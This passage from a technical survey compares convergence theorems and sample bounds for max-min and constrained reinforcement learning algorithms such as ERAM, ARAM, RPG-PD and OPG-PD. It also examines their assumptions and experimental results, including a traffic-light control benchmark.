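Ding and colleagues developed both cures for constrained Markov decision processes. By their account, they were the first to prove a convergence rate for the final policy of a method that updates policy and multiplier together with the same constant step size. Their regularized method, RPG-PD (regularized policy gradient primal-dual), seeks the saddle point of

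V_0(π) + λ(V_1(π) − c_1) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2).

The policy takes a natural gradient step on this payoff, and the multiplier moves to

λ − η(V_1(π) − c_1 + τλ),

or to the nearest point of a fixed interval. A small lower limit on every action probability keeps the logarithms in the entropy bonus bounded.

Their theorem has the same structure as the two-action calculation. The distance from the regularized saddle point shrinks by a factor of e^(−ητ) per round, down to a floor proportional to η/τ. Coming within ε of the constrained optimum requires τ proportional to ε² to limit the bias, and η proportional to ε⁴ to lower the floor. The number of rounds is therefore proportional to 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about 64 times as many rounds, while the averaged policies in the regret argument need four times as many.

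RPG-PD also has a version for log-linear policies. Its bound adds a term for the regression errors divided by τ, so errors in the fitted action values loosen the bound more as the regularization gets weaker. The same 1/ε⁶ rate requires squared regression errors proportional to ε⁸.

The optimistic method, OPG-PD, keeps two copies of the policy and two of the multiplier. In each round it takes a trial step with the gradient from the previous round, then evaluates the gradient at the trial point and uses it for the actual step. The policy update is a projected gradient step in each state. The method uses no regularization, and the distance from its iterates to the set of optimal policy-multiplier pairs shrinks geometrically.

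That result requires stronger conditions. Every state must have a positive starting probability, and all optimal policies must share the same state visitation frequencies. The guaranteed rate also falls at least as fast as the inverse fourth power of the number of states, and there is no version for function approximation. With γ = 0.9, the theorem allows a step size of at most 0.000125, even with only two actions.

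In their experiments, Ding and colleagues used step sizes of 0.05 to 0.2, at least 400 times what the theorem allows. OPG-PD still converged geometrically, and it converged fastest with the largest step size. Variants with multiplicative updates also converged, but more slowly.

The comparison with other methods used one random tabular problem with an optimal reward of 8.16. Every method used a step size of 0.1. The plain natural gradient method kept oscillating and ended with a policy that violated the constraint. RPG-PD with τ = 0.08 oscillated at first, then settled slightly below the optimal reward. OPG-PD reached the optimal reward almost without oscillating. PID control was equally smooth but settled far below the optimal reward.

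This last result seems inconsistent with the HASARD comparison, where PID control beat the plain update everywhere. But it comes from one problem with one random seed, and a PID controller's performance depends on how its three gains are tuned, so it is weak evidence about PID control in general.

The tests of different regularization strengths are more informative. With η = 0.1, RPG-PD settled for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05 but kept oscillating for τ = 0.01. Reducing η to 0.01 reduced the oscillation at τ = 0.01 and gave the best reward of the three, but convergence was slower. The limit h < 2c/(36 + c²) predicts this pattern. Three methods with an inner loop, each with 53 multiplier updates and 20 policy steps per update, also oscillated.

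### Entropy on the weights

Byeon and colleagues apply regularization to the max-min problem itself. Their algorithm ERAM, short for "entropy-regularized adversary for max-min" learning, looks for the saddle point of

Σ_k w_k V_k(π) + τH(π) − τ_w H(w),

where H(w) = −Σ_k w_k log w_k is the entropy of the weights. The adversary minimizes this expression, so the last term rewards it for spreading its weight.

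With that term, the adversary's best response is

w_k proportional to exp(−V_k(π)/τ_w),

which changes smoothly when two returns trade places, instead of jumping from one to the other. Yu and colleagues describe a similar jump in constrained learning, where the exact response to a fixed policy is a multiplier of zero below the limit and the maximum above it. A quadratic penalty makes that response continuous.

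Substituting the smooth response into the payoff shows what the learner maximizes, apart from its own entropy bonus:

−τ_w log Σ_k exp(−V_k(π)/τ_w).

This is a smoothed minimum that never exceeds the lowest return and is at most τ_w log K below it, so for small τ_w it is close to the max-min objective. When τ_w is large compared with the differences between the returns, it is approximately a constant plus the average return, minus the variance of the K returns divided by 2τ_w. The variance term is then small, so the objective penalizes unequal returns only weakly.

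Both players have closed-form updates when the policy is a softmax table. The learner's is

π_{t+1}(a|s) proportional to π_t(a|s)^(1 − ητ) exp(η Q_{w,τ}(s,a)),

where Q_{w,τ} is the current policy's weighted action value including future entropy bonuses. The adversary's is

w_{t+1,k} proportional to [ w_{t,k} exp(−η_w V_k(π_t)) ]^β, with β = 1/(1 + η_w τ_w).

This is the multiplicative update raised to the power β, which pulls the weights toward equality. In the earlier example with weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), returns (8, 5, 2, 9) and η_w = 0.1, the plain update gave (0.317, 0.321, 0.289, 0.072). With τ_w = 2, β is 0.83 and the new weights are (0.310, 0.313, 0.287, 0.090). As β falls from one toward zero, the update keeps less of the old weights and moves closer to the best response to the latest returns.

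DRATS uses almost the same rule, with 1 − η_w τ_w in place of β. Byeon and colleagues prefer their version because β stays between zero and one for any positive η_w and τ_w. With entropy instead of a squared penalty, the adversary also doesn't need a projection.

### ARAM's reference weights

Pulling the weights toward equality treats all reward functions alike, including those that are already well served. The variant ARAM ("adaptively regularized") pulls them toward reference weights b instead, by replacing the entropy with minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of w from b. If j is the reward function with the lowest return in the latest batch, then

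b_k is proportional to exp( E[ r_k(s,a) r_j(s,a) ] ),

and the adversary's update becomes

w_{t+1,k} proportional to [ w_{t,k} exp(−η_w V_k(π_t)) ]^β b_k^(1 − β).

The method gives a large reference weight to the worst reward function and to others that tend to rise and fall with it. For example, if long queues on the north road usually coincide with long queues on the south road, both roads get a large reference weight, even though only one is the worst.

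Byeon and colleagues say that b captures correlation, but the formula does not subtract the average rewards, so b also depends on their size and sign. Suppose two rewards are always −2 and −1. The first is the worst, the products are 4 and 2, and the reference weights are (0.88, 0.12), as intended. Adding 3 to both rewards at every step leaves the max-min policy unchanged, but the rewards become 1 and 2, the products become 1 and 2, and the reference weights become (0.27, 0.73), which favor the better-served reward function. The rule suits waiting times, which count as negative rewards, but with positive rewards it can shift weight away from the worst-served reward function, although the term with V_k still shifts weight toward it.

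### The convergence theorem and its condition

For ERAM with a tabular softmax policy and exact returns, Byeon and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence from any starting point. They set η = ε/τ and β = 1 − ε² for a small ε, so that the adversary moves more slowly than the learner. The errors in the logarithms of the action probabilities, in the weights and in the action values then shrink at least as fast as (1 − ε²/2)^t. The result holds if ε is at most 48(1 − γ)/121, which is about 0.04 for γ = 0.9. At that limit, the errors shrink a hundredfold in at most about 5,900 rounds.

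The theorem also requires a minimum amount of weight entropy:

τ_w ≥ 12K (r_max + τ log|A|)² / ( τ(1 − γ)⁴ ),

where r_max is the largest size of any reward. Take four reward functions, four actions, r_max = 1, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The right-hand side is then about 6.2 million, while no return can exceed 10 in size. The saddle-point weights differ from one quarter by less than a millionth. In the smoothed minimum, the variance term is at most 0.000008, so the policy that ERAM provably finds is, for practical purposes, the one that maximizes the average return plus an entropy bonus.

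In the game with rewards (3,0) and (0,1), τ = 0.1 requires τ_w to be at least 2,261, even with γ = 0, where the condition is mildest. This keeps the weights nearly equal, so the first action earns about 1.5 and the second about 0.5, and the policy almost always plays the first. Its lowest return is about 0.00005, compared with a max-min value of 0.75.

Choosing a different τ doesn't help, because the right-hand side is smallest at τ = r_max/log|A|, where it equals 48K r_max log|A|/(1 − γ)⁴. In the first example this is still 2.7 million. Two returns can differ by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ), so in every problem with at least two reward functions and two actions, the largest guaranteed saddle-point weight exceeds the smallest by no more than about 3%.

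Byeon and colleagues remark that the regularized solution is close to the original max-min solution if both coefficients are small enough. This is true of the game, but the theorem does not cover such coefficients. It proves convergence for coefficients that make the regularized game almost unrelated to maximizing the minimum.

The proof shows where the condition comes from. It bounds three errors: the policy's distance from the saddle point, the weights' distance, and a correction for the fact that changing weights can make the action values fall. Each error in the next round is at most a weighted sum of the three current ones. The bounds shrink only if the feedback between policy and weights is weak enough, which the proof ensures by requiring

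2K M Q_max/(τ τ_w) ≤ (1 − γ)/3.

Here Q_max bounds the regularized action values, and M measures how strongly a change in the policy can affect the returns. Using this inequality directly lowers the required τ_w in the example from 6.2 million to 5.3 million. The argument works only if the left-hand side is below 1 − γ, which still requires a τ_w of about 1.8 million, so better constants alone would not make the theorem useful.

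The convergence theorem of Yu and colleagues for constrained problems places a similar limit on feedback. It requires the product of two sensitivities, of the policy to the multiplier and of the multiplier to the policy, to be below one. Stronger regularization of the multiplier reduces this product.

With estimated returns, ERAM's errors shrink to a level proportional to δ/ε² instead of to zero. Here δ is the largest error in any estimated action value. For γ = 0.9, the proof requires ε to be at most about 0.03, so the factor 1/ε² multiplies the estimation error by more than a thousand. (The derivation subtracts one small term that it should add, which changes a constant but not the form of the result.) The bound on δ must hold at every state and action, not just on average. Together with a simulator that can start anywhere, this bound leads to a bound on the number of samples.

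Optimistic multiplicative updates may avoid the large coefficient. Byeon and colleagues say that a proof by Cen and colleagues for games with these updates also applies to the max-min problem if both players have the same step size and, after rescaling, the same entropy coefficient. The proof does not cover ERAM, whose updates are not optimistic and whose step sizes are unequal.

### Tabular tests far outside the condition

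ERAM's tabular experiments do not satisfy the condition. They used γ = 0.95, rewards between 1 and 20, and τ = τ_w = 0.05. The theorem would require τ_w to be roughly 30 to 90 billion, depending on the numbers of actions and reward functions.

The algorithm still converged in experiments. Byeon and colleagues generated 50 random problems in each of three sizes, with two to four states, two to four actions and two to six reward functions. The average Nash gap, which is the duality gap of the game without regularization, fell quickly toward zero within 5,000 steps in all three sizes, and the weights settled too. ARAM's gap fell similarly in problems with ten reward functions. On three further problems, ERAM approached the optimal value while the perturbed-copies method kept oscillating.

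So the condition is far from necessary, at least in small random problems. The adversary's step size was at most a hundredth of the learner's, and the policy had an entropy bonus. In the two-action game, that combination is enough to make the updates settle down without any penalty on the weights. The same mechanism may explain these results, but the published proof does not show this.

### Traffic lights

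Byeon and colleagues tested ERAM and ARAM, with PPO as the learner, on a simulated junction of four roads with four lanes each. The Base-4 and Asym-4 scenarios have one reward function per road, and Asym-16 has one per lane. In Asym-4 and Asym-16, how often cars turn depends on where they come from. Each score is the lowest return of a trained policy over 32 episodes, averaged over five training runs.

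| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1160 | −2696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1387 | −2732 | −17,334 |
| Perturbed copies | −1681 | −3510 | −23,663 |
| GGF-PPO | −1731 | −3501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN | −1838 | −3053 | −17,792 |
| Average reward | −2774 | −4245 | −27,499 |

The most useful comparison is between ERAM and GGF-PPO, which also uses PPO but shifts its weight abruptly to the worst return. ERAM's worst waiting time is 20% to 22% shorter in all three scenarios, which suggests that gradual, spread-out weights help. ERAM's advantage over GGF-DQN is much less certain, because it is under 3% with 16 lanes and the paper doesn't report how much these scores vary across runs.

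Tuning may account for some of the gains. For each scenario, Byeon and colleagues chose the best of 63 combinations of η_w and β, as well as several PPO settings. They describe no comparable search for the baselines.

The scores also depend on whether returns are averaged over training runs before or after taking the minimum. The 2024 paper on the perturbed copies averaged first. On that measure, with 16 lanes, its method scores −17,754 instead of −23,663, and ERAM scores −15,259 instead of −17,334. The large difference for the perturbed copies means that separate runs neglected different lanes, which averaging concealed. Averaging first in effect evaluates a mixture of the five trained policies, so the newer measure, which takes the minimum first, is the right test of a single policy.

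Dropping the perturbed copies saves memory and time. Each weight update in the four-road scenarios involves 13,704 network parameters instead of 274,084. Training in Base-4 took 111 minutes for ERAM and 120 for ARAM, compared with 346 for the method that uses perturbed copies. GGF-PPO took 122 minutes, so smoothing the weights adds no noticeable training time to a PPO-based method.

### What the settings and other tasks add

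The ablations tested all 63 combinations of η_w and β. ERAM did poorly when β was close to zero, where the adversary's weights depend only on the latest estimates. ARAM did worst when β was close to one, where the reference weights have little effect. ARAM was less sensitive to these settings overall. In Base-4, its scores ranged from roughly −1300 to −1700 across the combinations, while ERAM's ranged from about −2000 to −6000.

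With 16 lanes, ARAM performed best at β = 0.01. At this setting, the adversary has almost no memory, and its weights come from the current returns and the latest reference weights. Part of ARAM's success there therefore comes from a rule quite different from the slow mirror descent in ERAM's theory.

The theorem doesn't cover these neural policies trained with PPO, and there is no theorem for ARAM even in the tabular case. The coefficients are also far smaller than the theorem's. PPO's entropy coefficient was 10⁻⁶, and the best ERAM setting for Base-4 corresponds to a τ_w of about 2.5. With that τ_w, if the estimated returns of two roads differ by 10, the adversary's best response gives the worse road about 55 times as much weight. With the theorem's coefficients, the two weights would be practically equal.

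Results on three other tasks point the same way, with smaller margins in two of them:

| Method | Species conservation | Robot arm with four targets | Larger Four-Room maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | 31 | 25.27 | 1.80 |
| ERAM | 27 | 25.13 | 1.56 |
| Perturbed copies | 27 | 23.54 | 1.02 |
| GGF-PPO | 27 | 24.32 | 1.47 |
| GGF-DQN | 22 | 23.90 | 0.02 |
| Average reward | 4 | 22.44 | 0.12 |

In species conservation, ERAM only ties with GGF-PPO and the perturbed copies. The maze has two items of the scarcer type, so ARAM's score of 1.80 is close to the maximum of 2. GGF-PPO also does fairly well there, which suggests that an adversary that jumps between reward functions does not always seriously hurt performance when the learner updates gradually.

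## How many samples are needed and what approximation error costs

Theorems about max-min and constrained learning give rates such as 1/ε² or 1/ε^3.5 for reaching an error of ε, but the rates may be in samples, gradient evaluations or rounds. A sample is one step or one episode of experience. A gradient evaluation is a complete evaluation of the current policy, which may be assumed exact and could take millions of episodes. A round is one change of the weights, and in dual descent it includes an entire reinforcement learning run.

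The theorems also differ in whether they cover the final policy, a mixture, or an average over the run. The average can be taken before or after the minimum. If a learner in the running example alternates between a_1 and a_2, its average returns are (1.5, 1.5), so the minimum of its averages is 1.5, but the average of its minimums is 0. A bound on the minimum of the averages guarantees only that the mixture is good, while a bound on the average of the minimums implies that many individual policies are good.

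Some theorems don't bound the distance from the optimum. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees only that a gradient becomes small.

### ERAM's bound and its step-size parameter

Byeon and colleagues prove a sample bound for ERAM, their regularized max-min algorithm, with tabular softmax policies. The bound depends on a small parameter that sets both players' step sizes, written h here to distinguish it from the target error ε. A run takes on the order of 1/h² rounds. Errors of size δ in the action values leave a final error proportional to δ/h², so a target error of ε requires δ to be proportional to εh².

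Estimating one action value to within δ takes about 1/δ² independent rollouts. If the agent collects fresh rollouts from every state and action in every round, the total therefore grows as

|S||A| / (ε² h⁶),

up to logarithms and further factors of the horizon. The dependence on ε is as good as in ordinary reinforcement learning. But even at the largest h that the proof allows for γ = 0.9, about 0.03, 1/h⁶ is more than a billion.

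The bound also measures error relative to the heavily regularized saddle point, where the policy nearly maximizes the average return, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed to learn a max-min policy.

### Optimistic exploration with a table

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, avoid heavy regularization by settling for a mixture policy. Their objective, Tchebycheff scalarization, is a close relative of max-min. Let V_k* be the highest return that any policy can reach under reward function k alone, and let c_1 to c_K be fixed preferences that sum to one. The policy should minimize the largest weighted shortfall:

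max over k of c_k (V_k* − V_k(π)).

(They also add a constant to each V_k*.) With equal preferences, this matches the max-min objective if all the V_k* are equal, as in the running example. Otherwise the two objectives can differ a lot. In the game with rewards (3,0) and (0,1), the best achievable returns are 3 and 1. Equalizing the shortfalls means playing the first action three quarters of the time, which gives returns of (2.25, 0.25), whereas the max-min policy gives (0.75, 0.75).

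The algorithm uses multiplicative weights for the adversary. The learner estimates rewards and transitions by counting, then increases the value of each state-action pair by a bonus that shrinks as 1/√n after n visits. It computes the best policy for these inflated values, weighted by the adversary. If the values are too high, following the policy brings the agent to poorly known states, where new data correct the estimates. Because the V_k* are also unknown, the algorithm runs K auxiliary policies, one to estimate each V_k*, and each collects its own episodes.

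With episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the mixture's largest weighted shortfall comes within ε of the optimum after about

K H⁴ |S|² |A| / ε²

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. For four reward functions, 100 states, four actions and ten steps, that is 1.6 billion episodes at ε = 1, although no return can exceed 10. A grid over the traffic controller's observations, with 10^37 cells, is far out of reach.

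The method looks easy to adapt to the exact max-min objective. Replacing every V_k* with the same constant makes the largest shortfall equal to that constant minus the lowest return. The auxiliary policies are then unnecessary, which should remove the factor K.

A second algorithm by Qiu and colleagues explores before it is given any preferences. During exploration, the agent's only reward is its uncertainty about rewards and transitions. This exploration still takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε². Afterwards, the agent can plan for any number of preferences without collecting more data, which suits a game in which the adversary keeps changing the preference weights.

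Both results hold only in the tabular setting. Qiu and colleagues leave function approximation and last-iterate convergence to future work, but they note that the estimated transition model is enough to turn the mixture into a single policy.

### Why noisy returns bias the weights

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do without a separate adversary. They maximize a concave function f of the K expected returns directly, for policies with general parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient is

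Σ_k ∂_k f(V_1(π), …, V_K(π)) ∇V_k(π),

so the partial derivatives of f play the role of the weights. If f is the smoothed minimum −τ_w log Σ_k exp(−V_k/τ_w), they are exactly the entropy-regularized adversary's best response.

The agent has to compute these derivatives from estimated returns, so the derivatives are biased even if the return estimates are unbiased. Take the one-step running example with τ_w = 1 and a policy that plays a_1 60% of the time and a_2 otherwise. Its returns are (1.8, 1.2), and the correct weight on the first reward function is 0.354. From a single play, the agent observes either (3,0) or (0,3) and computes a weight of 0.047 or 0.953. On average the weight is 0.409, which is too high. If the agent averages the returns over eight plays before computing the weight, the average weight is still 0.379.

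If the derivatives of f change at a bounded rate, the bias is at most proportional to 1/√B for a batch of B episodes. Keeping the bias below ε therefore takes about 1/ε² episodes per round, which is why earlier policy-gradient methods needed 1/ε⁴ episodes in total.

### How multi-level Monte Carlo removes the bias

Multi-level Monte Carlo gets the small bias of a huge batch at the average cost of a small one. The agent draws a level q, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and plays 2^q episodes. Its estimate of a weight is

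(weight from the first episode) + 2^q × (weight from all 2^q episodes − weight from the first half of them).

If 2^q exceeds a cap, the agent plays one episode and keeps only the first term.

Level q has probability 2^(−q), which cancels the factor 2^q, so each level adds, on average, the difference between the weight from a batch of 2^q and the weight from a batch half that size. These differences telescope, leaving the expected weight from the largest allowed batch. Each level uses one episode on average, since it uses 2^q episodes with probability 2^(−q). With a cap of 10,000 there are 13 levels, so the agent gets the same bias as with an 8,192-episode batch while using about 13 episodes on average.

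The drawback is that the estimates are noisy. Suppose the agent draws level 3 in the example, and its first four plays are a_1 and its last four a_2. The estimated weight on the first reward function is then 0.047 + 8 × (0.5 − 0.047), or about 3.67, and the other weight is −2.67. Such weights do no harm as gradient coefficients if the steps are small enough. Ganesh and Aggarwal make the policy step roughly proportional to ε, which leads to about 1/ε² rounds, each using a logarithmic number of samples on average. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the total is of order 1/ε², which is the best possible.

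If the second derivatives of f also change at a bounded rate, ordinary averaging is enough. The bias then shrinks as 1/B, so about 1/ε rounds of about 1/ε episodes each are enough, for the same total of about 1/ε² episodes.

The theorem bounds the average of f over all the policies in the run, not f of their average returns, so at least half of the policies fall short of the optimum by at most twice the bound. One could evaluate a few of them and deploy the best, which isn't possible when only the mixture has a guarantee.

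### The exact minimum is excluded

The minimum does not meet the smoothness condition because its partial derivatives jump between 0 and 1 where a different return becomes the lowest. The smoothed minimum meets it, but its derivatives can change at a rate of up to about 0.35/τ_w. Smoothing can introduce an error of up to τ_w ln K, so coming within ε of the max-min value requires τ_w to be about ε/ln K. Ganesh and Aggarwal's variance bound contains the square of the derivatives' rate of change, so the policy steps have to be smaller by a further factor of ε². The total number of samples then rises from 1/ε² to roughly 1/ε⁴.

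A separate adversary avoids much of this problem. It sets the weights before the agent plays the episodes used to estimate the next policy gradient, so the gradient estimate is unbiased for those weights. Errors in the adversary's own estimates add to its regret, but independent errors largely cancel over many rounds. This lets Qiu and colleagues reach a sample complexity of 1/ε² even though the objective has kinks.

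Ganesh and Aggarwal's theorem also requires every eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix to be at least some fixed positive number for all policy parameters. Softmax policies don't satisfy this condition. In the running example's one-parameter class, the matrix is a single number, the variance of the feature, which falls from 0.67 at θ = 0 to 0.007 at θ = 5 and tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

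The Fisher condition holds for some Gaussian and Cauchy policies with clipped means, but those policies have a single peak, which limits what they can represent. The bound accounts for such limits with an added term, the square root of the transfer error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a transfer error of 0.0001 adds 1 to the bound, in a problem where returns can reach 100. A softmax table would make this term zero, but it violates the Fisher condition because adding the same number to all of a state's parameters doesn't change the policy.

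### One policy step per round with linear features

Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy converges for log-linear policies without the Fisher condition, though for constrained problems rather than max-min ones. With one regularized natural gradient step per multiplier step, their method needs about 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations. By their account, the best earlier last-iterate rate with function approximation was 1/ε⁴, and its proof needed the Fisher condition and allowed only one constraint.

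The exponent follows from how closely the policy tracks the multipliers. Near the best response, each policy step roughly squares the remaining error in the log-probabilities. If the policy starts close enough, its lag therefore stays proportional to (β/τ)², where β is the multiplier's step size. The lag distorts the multiplier's gradient, and two divisions amplify it:

1. The multipliers accumulate the distortion until a quadratic penalty with coefficient μ stops them, which divides it by μ.
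2. The final policy responds to errors in the multipliers at a rate proportional to 1/τ, which divides it by τ.

Both τ and μ bias the solution, so each must be proportional to ε. The resulting error is proportional to β²/ε⁴, so keeping it below ε requires β proportional to ε^2.5. Each round reduces the multipliers' remaining distance by a fraction of about βμ, so they need about 1/ε^3.5 rounds.

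From a poor starting policy, the analysis guarantees only that the lag shrinks by a constant factor, and the sample count rises to 1/ε⁵. A short initial run with fixed multipliers avoids this increase. Taking more policy steps per round also lowers the exponent, because each step squares the error again. The exponent falls to 2.75 with two steps and 2.375 with three, and approaches 2 when the inner loop is nearly complete.

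Errors in the action values pass through the same chain, with an extra division by τ at the start. If every fitted value is off by up to e, the log-probabilities are off by about e/τ, the multipliers by about e/(τμ), and the final returns by about e/(τ²μ). When τ and μ are proportional to ε, the error in the returns is proportional to e/ε³, so keeping it below ε requires e to be at most proportional to ε⁴.

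At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the theorem requires about 3,200 gradient evaluations and features that fit every policy's action values to within 0.0001 at every state and action. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, action values can reach 10 even before the multipliers and the entropy bonus enlarge them, so the features must be accurate to about one part in 100,000. If the features were accurate only to within 0.01 everywhere, the smallest ε the theorem could guarantee would be about 0.3.

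The regression must be just as precise, with an excess squared error at most proportional to ε⁸, or 10⁻⁸ here. Fitting 100 coefficients to rollouts whose returns have a variance of one then takes about 10 billion rollouts per gradient evaluation. The total number of rollouts grows as 1/ε^11.5, so counting only gradient evaluations leaves out nearly all of the work.

Lu and colleagues require an error of order ε⁴, the same order as in Ding and colleagues' *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. Lu and colleagues compare their ε⁴ with Ding and colleagues' ε⁸, but the ε⁸ applies to a squared error. The requirements differ in that Lu and colleagues bound the worst error over all states and actions, which is harder to achieve but removes the dependence on which states the policy visits.

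The fourth power arises because the guarantee is for the final policy. In Ganesh and Aggarwal's bound on the average, a root-mean-square error of e adds only e/(1 − γ). It seems possible to prove a max-min version of Lu and colleagues' theorem, because the weights are bounded and a quadratic penalty works there too, but the bound would still include the divisions by τ and μ. Lu and colleagues' experiments are tabular, and they leave large control tasks to later work.

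### When the environment itself is linear

Stronger structure removes the approximation error. In a linear mixture model, the transition probabilities are P(s'|s,a) = φ(s'|s,a)·θ, with known features and d unknown coefficients at each time step. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, study constrained problems of this kind in which the main reward function can change arbitrarily between episodes. Over T episodes, both the regret against the best fixed policy and the total constraint violation are of order

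√(d² H³ T),

up to logarithms. The average error per episode thus falls below ε after about d²H³/ε² episodes.

The bound applies when d is at least about H^3.5/ζ², where ζ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint. With H = 10 and ζ = 1, d must be at least about 3,200, and the episode count is about 10 billion divided by ε². The regret bound matches a known lower bound for unconstrained problems, so no algorithm can improve it much in general. An earlier bound for fixed rewards had H⁴ in place of H³. Yu, Bae and Lee remove a factor of H by giving transitions with noisy next values less weight in the regression.

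A max-min learner faces changing rewards because the adversary picks a new weighted reward in every round. As in the analysis of DRATS, the learner only needs low regret, so a regret bound for arbitrary rewards provides the learner's half of a max-min guarantee when there is no constraint.

The bounds are weaker for linear models in which the transition probabilities are inner products φ(s,a)·ψ(s') with ψ unknown. For these models, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) prove bounds of order T^(3/4) on regret and constraint violation over T episodes in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, so an average error of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ episodes.

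The weaker rate results from a conflict between two parts of the proof. Mixing the policy with a uniform one keeps the multiplier from growing too large. But each mixing also makes the set of possible value functions more complicated, and the estimates must be reliable for every function in that set. With n mixings, the logarithm of the set's effective size grows as n²d². The algorithm therefore mixes only occasionally, which controls the multiplier less tightly. In a pure max-min problem the weights already sum to one, so the mixing should be unnecessary, and perhaps the slower rate too.

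These theorems include no error term for transitions that are only approximately linear, so their guarantees don't apply if the features miss part of the dynamics.

### Fixed datasets and false saddle points

The adversary's task is harder with a fixed dataset, because the adversary needs the returns of every policy the learner passes through, including policies whose states barely appear in the data. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) avoids this difficulty in constrained problems by reweighting the recorded transitions to match a candidate policy's visit frequencies. The data then have to cover only the states and actions that an optimal policy visits.

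They also show that restricted function classes can create false saddle points, where neither player can gain by moving alone within its class but the policy is not optimal. This can happen even when the classes contain an optimal policy, its visit frequencies and the optimal action values for every combination of rewards.

The problem disappears if the value class contains the action values of every policy, not just the optimal ones, and the number of recorded transitions needed is then proportional to 1/ε². Exactly linear models, with transitions φ(s,a)·ψ(s'), satisfy this condition when the rewards are also linear in φ. A general network is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

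### Imitation against a linear class of rewards

In imitation learning, expert demonstrations are the scarce resource. In the apprenticeship method of Syed and Schapire, an adversary chooses the reward weights, and the error shrinks as 1/√n with n demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/n for an entropy-regularized version with rewards linear in d features.

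In their method, the adversary minimizes

g_τ(w) − Σ_k w_k V̂_k,

where V̂_k is the expert's average total of feature k in the demonstrations and g_τ is the regularized dual function. (Here w ranges over a ball instead of the simplex.) The loss is convex because g_τ is. With n demonstrations, the V̂_k are off by about 1/√n, which moves the minimizing weights by a similar amount in directions where the loss is curved. Near its minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so the excess loss is only about 1/n. This excess loss is proportional to the excess Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's.

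Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not assume that the expert visits every state. The bound holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert, but the error is then measured relative to the best reward in the class, so the approximation error remains in full.

The faster rate applies only to the divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference in expected return is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence, so the general guarantee for returns is still 1/√n. The sample count also excludes the environment interactions that the learner needs to solve for its policy.

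### The guarantees compared

The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, and ε is the target error. The first three rows cover max-min learning or closely related problems. The next four cover constrained problems, and their results would need adapting to max-min learning.

| Result | Problem | What it takes | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byeon and colleagues | max-min with very strong weight entropy | 1/(ε²h⁶) samples | final policy | softmax table, simulator that can start anywhere |
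| Qiu and colleagues | smallest worst shortfall | 1/ε² episodes | mixture | table |
| Ganesh and Aggarwal | smooth concave function of the returns | 1/ε² samples | average of f over the run | Fisher condition, small transfer error |
| Lu and colleagues | constrained | 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations | final policy | log-linear policy, values fitted to within ε⁴ |
| Yu, Bae and Lee, linear mixture | constrained, changing rewards | 1/ε² episodes | average over the run | exactly linear mixture transitions |
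| Yu, Bae and Lee, linear | constrained, changing losses | 1/ε⁴ episodes | average over the run | exactly linear transitions, losses and costs |
| Ko and colleagues | constrained, fixed dataset | 1/ε² recorded transitions | returned policy | value class contains every policy's action values |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | imitation | 1/ε expert trajectories, for a divergence of ε | returned policy | linear rewards, access to the environment |
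| Liu and colleagues | worst case over a set of utilities | 1/ε² rounds, for a squared gradient of ε | average squared gradient over the run | strongly concave adversary problem |

### Neural policies and stationary points

Liu and colleagues analyze projected gradient descent-ascent for policies with general parameters. The learner improves the policy against the worst utility in a set, where a utility is any suitable function of the policy's visit frequencies. In each round, an adversary takes many small steps to find the worst utility for the current policy, and the learner then takes one step, in effect following the gradient of its worst-case performance.

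For this gradient to exist and change smoothly, the adversary's problem must be strongly concave, so that its best response is unique and changes gradually. Liu and colleagues present learning under worst-case rewards and constrained learning as special cases of their framework, but the payoff in both is linear in the adversary's variables and therefore not strongly concave. The convergence theorem doesn't cover either case without modification, and max-min learning has the same problem. Adding a quadratic penalty on the weights would satisfy the condition, but a smaller penalty would require the learner to take smaller steps.

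Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the average squared gradient shrinks, at a stated rate of 1/√T over T rounds, to a level set by estimation errors. A small gradient doesn't show that the policy is close to optimal, because the return isn't concave in the parameters. Suppose a softmax policy in the one-step running example plays a_1 99.98% of the time and each of the other two actions 0.01%. Its lowest return is 0.0004, compared with a max-min value of 1.5. Yet the gradient of that return has a length of about 0.0005, so the policy would count as stationary under a tolerance of 0.001.

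The problem is concave in the visit frequencies, so if the learner could choose them directly, every stationary point would be optimal. Liu and colleagues use this to derive a global guarantee, but only for the tabular case with a known model. For parameterized policies, global results usually combine the Fisher condition with a small transfer error. Ordinary networks do not satisfy the Fisher condition. In a network with units of the form max(z, 0), doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. The policy therefore does not change along that direction in parameter space, and the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue. The transfer error is also unknown in advance.

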